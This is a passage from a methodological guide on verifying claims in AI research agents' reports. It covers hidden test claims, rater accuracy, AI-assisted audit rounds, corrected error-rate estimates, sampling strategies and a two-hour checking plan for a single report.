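Omissions need a different test because there is no sentence to alter. One option is to delete a contrary study that the report originally described and see whether raters notice.

Raters may also learn to recognize test claims. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), workers can spot test questions that a project repeats from a small pool. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites research showing that workers can also collude to identify them. Altering new sentences for each report makes both recognition and collusion harder.

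A rule of thumb cited in the 2021 paper is to use as many test claims as the square root of the number of labels a rater provides, so ten for a rater who labels 100 claims. Ten test claims are enough to notice someone who isn't trying, but too few to measure a person's accuracy. A rater who gets seven of ten right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 40% to 89%. It is safer to combine results from many raters and report accuracy for the project as a whole.

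### How specialists did on their own

Huang and colleagues used their test claims to measure the accuracy of PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each student had published as first author in the area they were judging, and each proposed six research questions in that area. Three research agents wrote reports on these questions, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. This gave fifteen reports in total, which implies that there were only five students.

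The students judged about 40 sentences per report, chosen for importance and risk of being wrong. About a quarter of these sentences were test claims. The students knew there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to get full pay.

The students judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%). Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them were false. The students' main mistake was accepting false claims. Only 23 claims were true, so at least 33 of the students' 56 errors came from accepting false ones, and all 56 did if they judged every true claim correctly.

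The students' accuracy on an ordinary report could be much higher than 60.8%, because most claims in such a report are true. If the students accepted 90% of the true test claims, they must have caught about 55% of the false ones. On a report with 15% of its claims wrong, a rater with those rates would be right about 85% of the time but would still miss almost half of the errors. Projects should therefore report accuracy on true and false test claims separately.

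### How auditing raised their accuracy

The students then went over the same claims in three more rounds, each with help from a new AI checker. Every round had four steps:

1. The checker judged each claim and gave its reasons.
2. If its verdict differed from the current label, the student compared the evidence on both sides.
3. The student changed the label only if the checker's evidence or reasoning was stronger.
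4. The revised labels became the starting point for the next round.

The researchers didn't say how good each checker was. They told the students that both the checkers and their own earlier verdicts contained errors.

| Round | AI checker | Claims that needed a student's work | Share of the students' time | Test claims right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
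| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The project's total of over 400 expert-hours includes the researchers' own work on a separate set of claims. Based on the table, settling a disputed claim took a little over half as long as judging a claim from scratch in the first audit round, and about 30% as long in the next two.

A project could save more time by skipping some disputes. The researchers recalculated the results as if the students had settled only a random three quarters of the disputes in each round, and final accuracy was still 89.5%. With a quarter settled, it was 76.2%.

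Huang and colleagues also compared each student's verdict before and after the student saw the checker's verdict. The published shares match the first audit round, in which accuracy rose from 60.8% to 80.4%.

| Student alone | AI checker | Student after the audit | Share of test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
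| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

Students accepted the checker's correction 80% of the time when they were wrong and the checker was right, and kept their right answer 83% of the time when the checker was wrong. In the last row, the student and the checker had both accepted the same false claim or rejected the same true one, so they usually had no dispute to settle. Auditing only the cases where a rater and one checker disagree can't reveal the errors they share.

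### How much of the gain came from auditing

The students improved a great deal, but the study can't establish why. They saw the same claims up to four times, and nobody in the study rechecked claims without AI help. The checkers also changed from round to round, so the effect of a better checker can't be separated from the effect of seeing a claim again. Accuracy also rose when the researchers had AI systems audit each other's verdicts, so some of the gain may come from combining two attempts at the same claim, whether a person or an AI combines them.

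The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because 84% of the test claims were false, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The students' accuracy after round 2 was barely higher, at 85.3%, and only their final 90.9% was clearly higher. The published figures combine true and false claims, so part of the improvement may have come from students becoming more willing to reject claims.

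These results seem to conflict with those of Jain and colleagues, whose crowd raters over-relied on an AI checker's reasoning and verdicts. But the two groups reacted in much the same way:

| | Accuracy when the AI was right, without and with its verdict | Accuracy when the AI was wrong, without and with its verdict | How often the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD students, first audit | 62% → 92% | 59% → 49% | 73% |
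| Crowd raters | 71% → 86% | 62% → about 45% | 61% |

(The students' figures are calculated from the shares in the previous table. Those for the crowd raters compare separate groups of people.)

Wrong verdicts also misled the students, though somewhat less. The students still gained overall because the checker was right more often and they accepted so many of its corrections. The crowd raters' results cover only sentences the AI was unsure about.

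Other differences could have mattered. The students recorded their own verdict before they saw the checker's, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. The students also knew the subject and had much more time per claim. Neither study tested these explanations. Pay and practice alone probably don't explain the difference, since verdicts still misled crowd raters who could earn a bonus for accuracy and crowd raters who had practised. A proper test would randomly assign specialists to see the AI's verdict before judging, after judging, or not at all, and give all three groups a chance to reconsider their judgments.

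In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) report an even larger benefit from AI help. They gave eight reviewers an hour to find errors planted in an AI-written research paper. Four reviewers could question an AI assistant with access to the agent's records, and found an average of 3.50 errors each. The other four had only the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25. Some planted errors may have been visible only in the records, so it is unclear how much the assistant itself contributed.

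A project should try the audit procedure if specialists are available and the checker is usually more accurate than they are. Each specialist should record a verdict first, then see the checker's verdict and evidence wherever the two verdicts differ. To find out whether this works, the project could test it on new claims and score the true and false ones separately.

### Estimating the true error rate

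Test claims also make it possible to correct for raters' mistakes. Suppose raters flag 70% of wrong claims and 10% of sound ones. In a report with 200 claims, 30 of them wrong, they would flag 21 wrong claims and 17 sound ones. They would therefore flag 38 claims, or 19%, although only 15% are wrong.

A project would see only the 19%, but it can work backwards:

$$e = \frac{f - a}{c - a} = \frac{0.19 - 0.10}{0.70 - 0.10} = 0.15$$

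Here f is the share of claims that raters flag, c is the share of wrong claims they catch, a is the share of sound claims they flag by mistake, and e is the estimated true error rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent formula, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, to correct AI judges' scores. The formula works equally well for human raters.

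The raters in this example are right about 87% of the time, but their flagged rate is more than a quarter higher than the true error rate. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that labeling errors can distort a study's conclusions even when accuracy and agreement are high. These raters' flagged rate is too high when fewer than 25% of claims are wrong and too low when more than 25% are.

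The corrected estimate can be very uncertain, because c and a are themselves estimates. An approximate 95% margin of error is:

$$\pm\,\frac{1.96}{c-a}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}+\frac{e^2c(1-c)}{m_w}+\frac{(1-e)^2a(1-a)}{m_s}}$$

Here n is the number of ordinary claims rated, and $m_w$ and $m_s$ are the numbers of wrong and sound test claims used to measure the raters' accuracy. With 200 ordinary claims and 50 test claims of each kind, the estimate is 15% plus or minus 15 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 450 test claims, even with an unlimited number of ordinary ones. That many test claims are rarely worth collecting for one report, but a large rating project could collect them over time.

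The mix of sound and wrong test claims also affects the margin. With 100 test claims, the margin is about 14 points if 80 are sound and 20 are wrong, but 21 points if 20 are sound and 80 are wrong. Sound test claims help more because most of the report's claims are sound, so a small error in estimating *a* has a large effect. Huang and colleagues' set has four false claims for every true one, which makes it good for learning which errors specialists miss but poor for this calculation. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each kind and using the results to choose the rest.

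The correction can also fail completely. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one dataset were negative because the dataset had only three known-answer items of one kind. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when c is close to a, meaning the judge can hardly tell wrong claims from sound ones. A flagged rate near zero is not reassuring if the judge misses most errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that such a rate provides no information about the true rate without independent human labels.

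Even a large set of test claims can give a wrong estimate of the error rate if the test claims are easier to judge than ordinary ones. Suppose raters flag 19% of ordinary claims, and on the test claims they catch 70% of planted errors and wrongly flag 10% of sound claims. Those rates imply that 15% of ordinary claims are wrong. If raters catch only 50% of natural errors, the figure rises to 22.5%. If they instead catch 70% of natural errors but wrongly flag 15% of ordinary sound claims, it falls to about 7%.

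### Random and targeted checks

A random sample of claims represents the whole report but can easily miss all its errors. If 20 of 200 sentences are wrong and a rater checks 20 at random, the chance that none of the wrong ones is in the sample is:

$$\frac{\binom{180}{20}}{\binom{200}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

If the rater catches only 70% of the errors in the sample, the chance of finding none rises to about 22%. Even a perfect rater who finds no errors in 20 random sentences can't rule out that 26 sentences in the report are wrong.

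Targeted checks find more errors that matter. Huang and colleagues scored each claim's importance from 1 to 5, where 5 means the report's main conclusion would fail without it. In one example quota, 40% of the sample came from level 5, 35% from level 4, and none from level 1. Within each level, they favored claims that an AI checker had marked as unsupported.

The error rate in a sample of claims chosen because they are risky doesn't apply to the whole report. Excluding the deliberately false test claims, 27% of the claims in Huang and colleagues' test set were unsupported. That isn't an estimate of the share of unsupported claims in research reports, because the researchers had looked for risky claims.

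A project can combine both kinds of check if it records how it chose each claim. In the heart disease study, an AI checker had accepted thousands of claims. To find out how many were wrong, the researchers had a second AI system judge a sample of 300, and it disputed 11. A clinical expert then reviewed all 11 and another 89 chosen at random from the other 289, without seeing any AI verdicts. The expert found errors in 3 of the 11 disputed claims (27.3%) and 2 of the 89 others (2.2%).

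Simply adding these together gives 5 errors in 100 claims, or 5%. But disputed claims made up 11% of the expert's review and less than 4% of the original sample, so each group has to count in proportion to its real size:

$$\frac{289}{300}\times 2.2\% + \frac{11}{300}\times 27.3\% \approx 3.2\%$$

The 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 6.7%. Disputed claims were about 12 times as likely to be wrong, so checking them was a good use of the expert's time. But only the random group could show how many errors both AI systems had missed.

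### A two-hour plan for one report

In two hours, a rater can check about 20 claims in a report that makes 200. The plan below is for a rater without specialist knowledge.

| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Draw ten claims at random, then read the report. Mark the four claims that its conclusion most depends on and five others that look risky. | 20 |
| Compare the ten random claims with their cited pages, at three minutes each. | 30 |
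| Check the four most important claims, at ten minutes each. Judge the source and search beyond it. | 40 |
| Compare the five risky claims with their cited pages, at three minutes each. | 15 |
| Search for evidence that the report leaves out. | 10 |
| Write up the results. | 5 |

Three minutes is a tight limit. Jain and colleagues' raters took about 2.4 minutes per sentence without AI help, and those sentences came from ordinary chatbot answers. A rater who runs out of time on a randomly chosen claim should record "cannot tell". Replacing the claim with an easier one would make the report look better than it is.

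Risky claims include those an automated checker has rejected and those with the warning signs described earlier, such as a vague source for an exact figure. If a risky or important claim is also in the random sample, the rater should check it once, count the result in the sample too, and use the time saved to check another claim.

A rater learns little about one report by checking ten random claims. Even if all ten are supported, as many as 50 of its 200 claims could plausibly be unsupported. These checks are mainly useful when combined across many reports by the same agent, but they can also expose a very bad report. A sensible rule is to send the report back if two or more of the ten claims are unsupported. A rater who made no checking errors would then send back about 8% of reports in which 5% of claims are unsupported, and 63% of those in which 20% are.

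The rater should ask an expert to look at a claim if the report's conclusion depends on it and any of these is true:

- Ten minutes of checking has not settled it.
- Credible sources disagree about it.
- Judging it takes technical knowledge that the rater lacks.
- An automated checker reaches a different verdict after the rater has recorded one, and the evidence doesn't clearly favor either.

The expert should get the claim, the relevant passages and a list of the searches already made, but should see the rater's verdict only after recording their own.

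Every claim that nobody examined gets the label "not checked" instead of "cannot tell". The results for one report might read:

| Group | Supported | Not supported or contradicted | Cannot tell | Sent to an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random claims | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nine chosen claims | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The other 181 claims are "not checked". If the ratings become training data, the developer should leave those claims out, because treating them as approved would reward the agent for any errors the rater didn't have time to look for.
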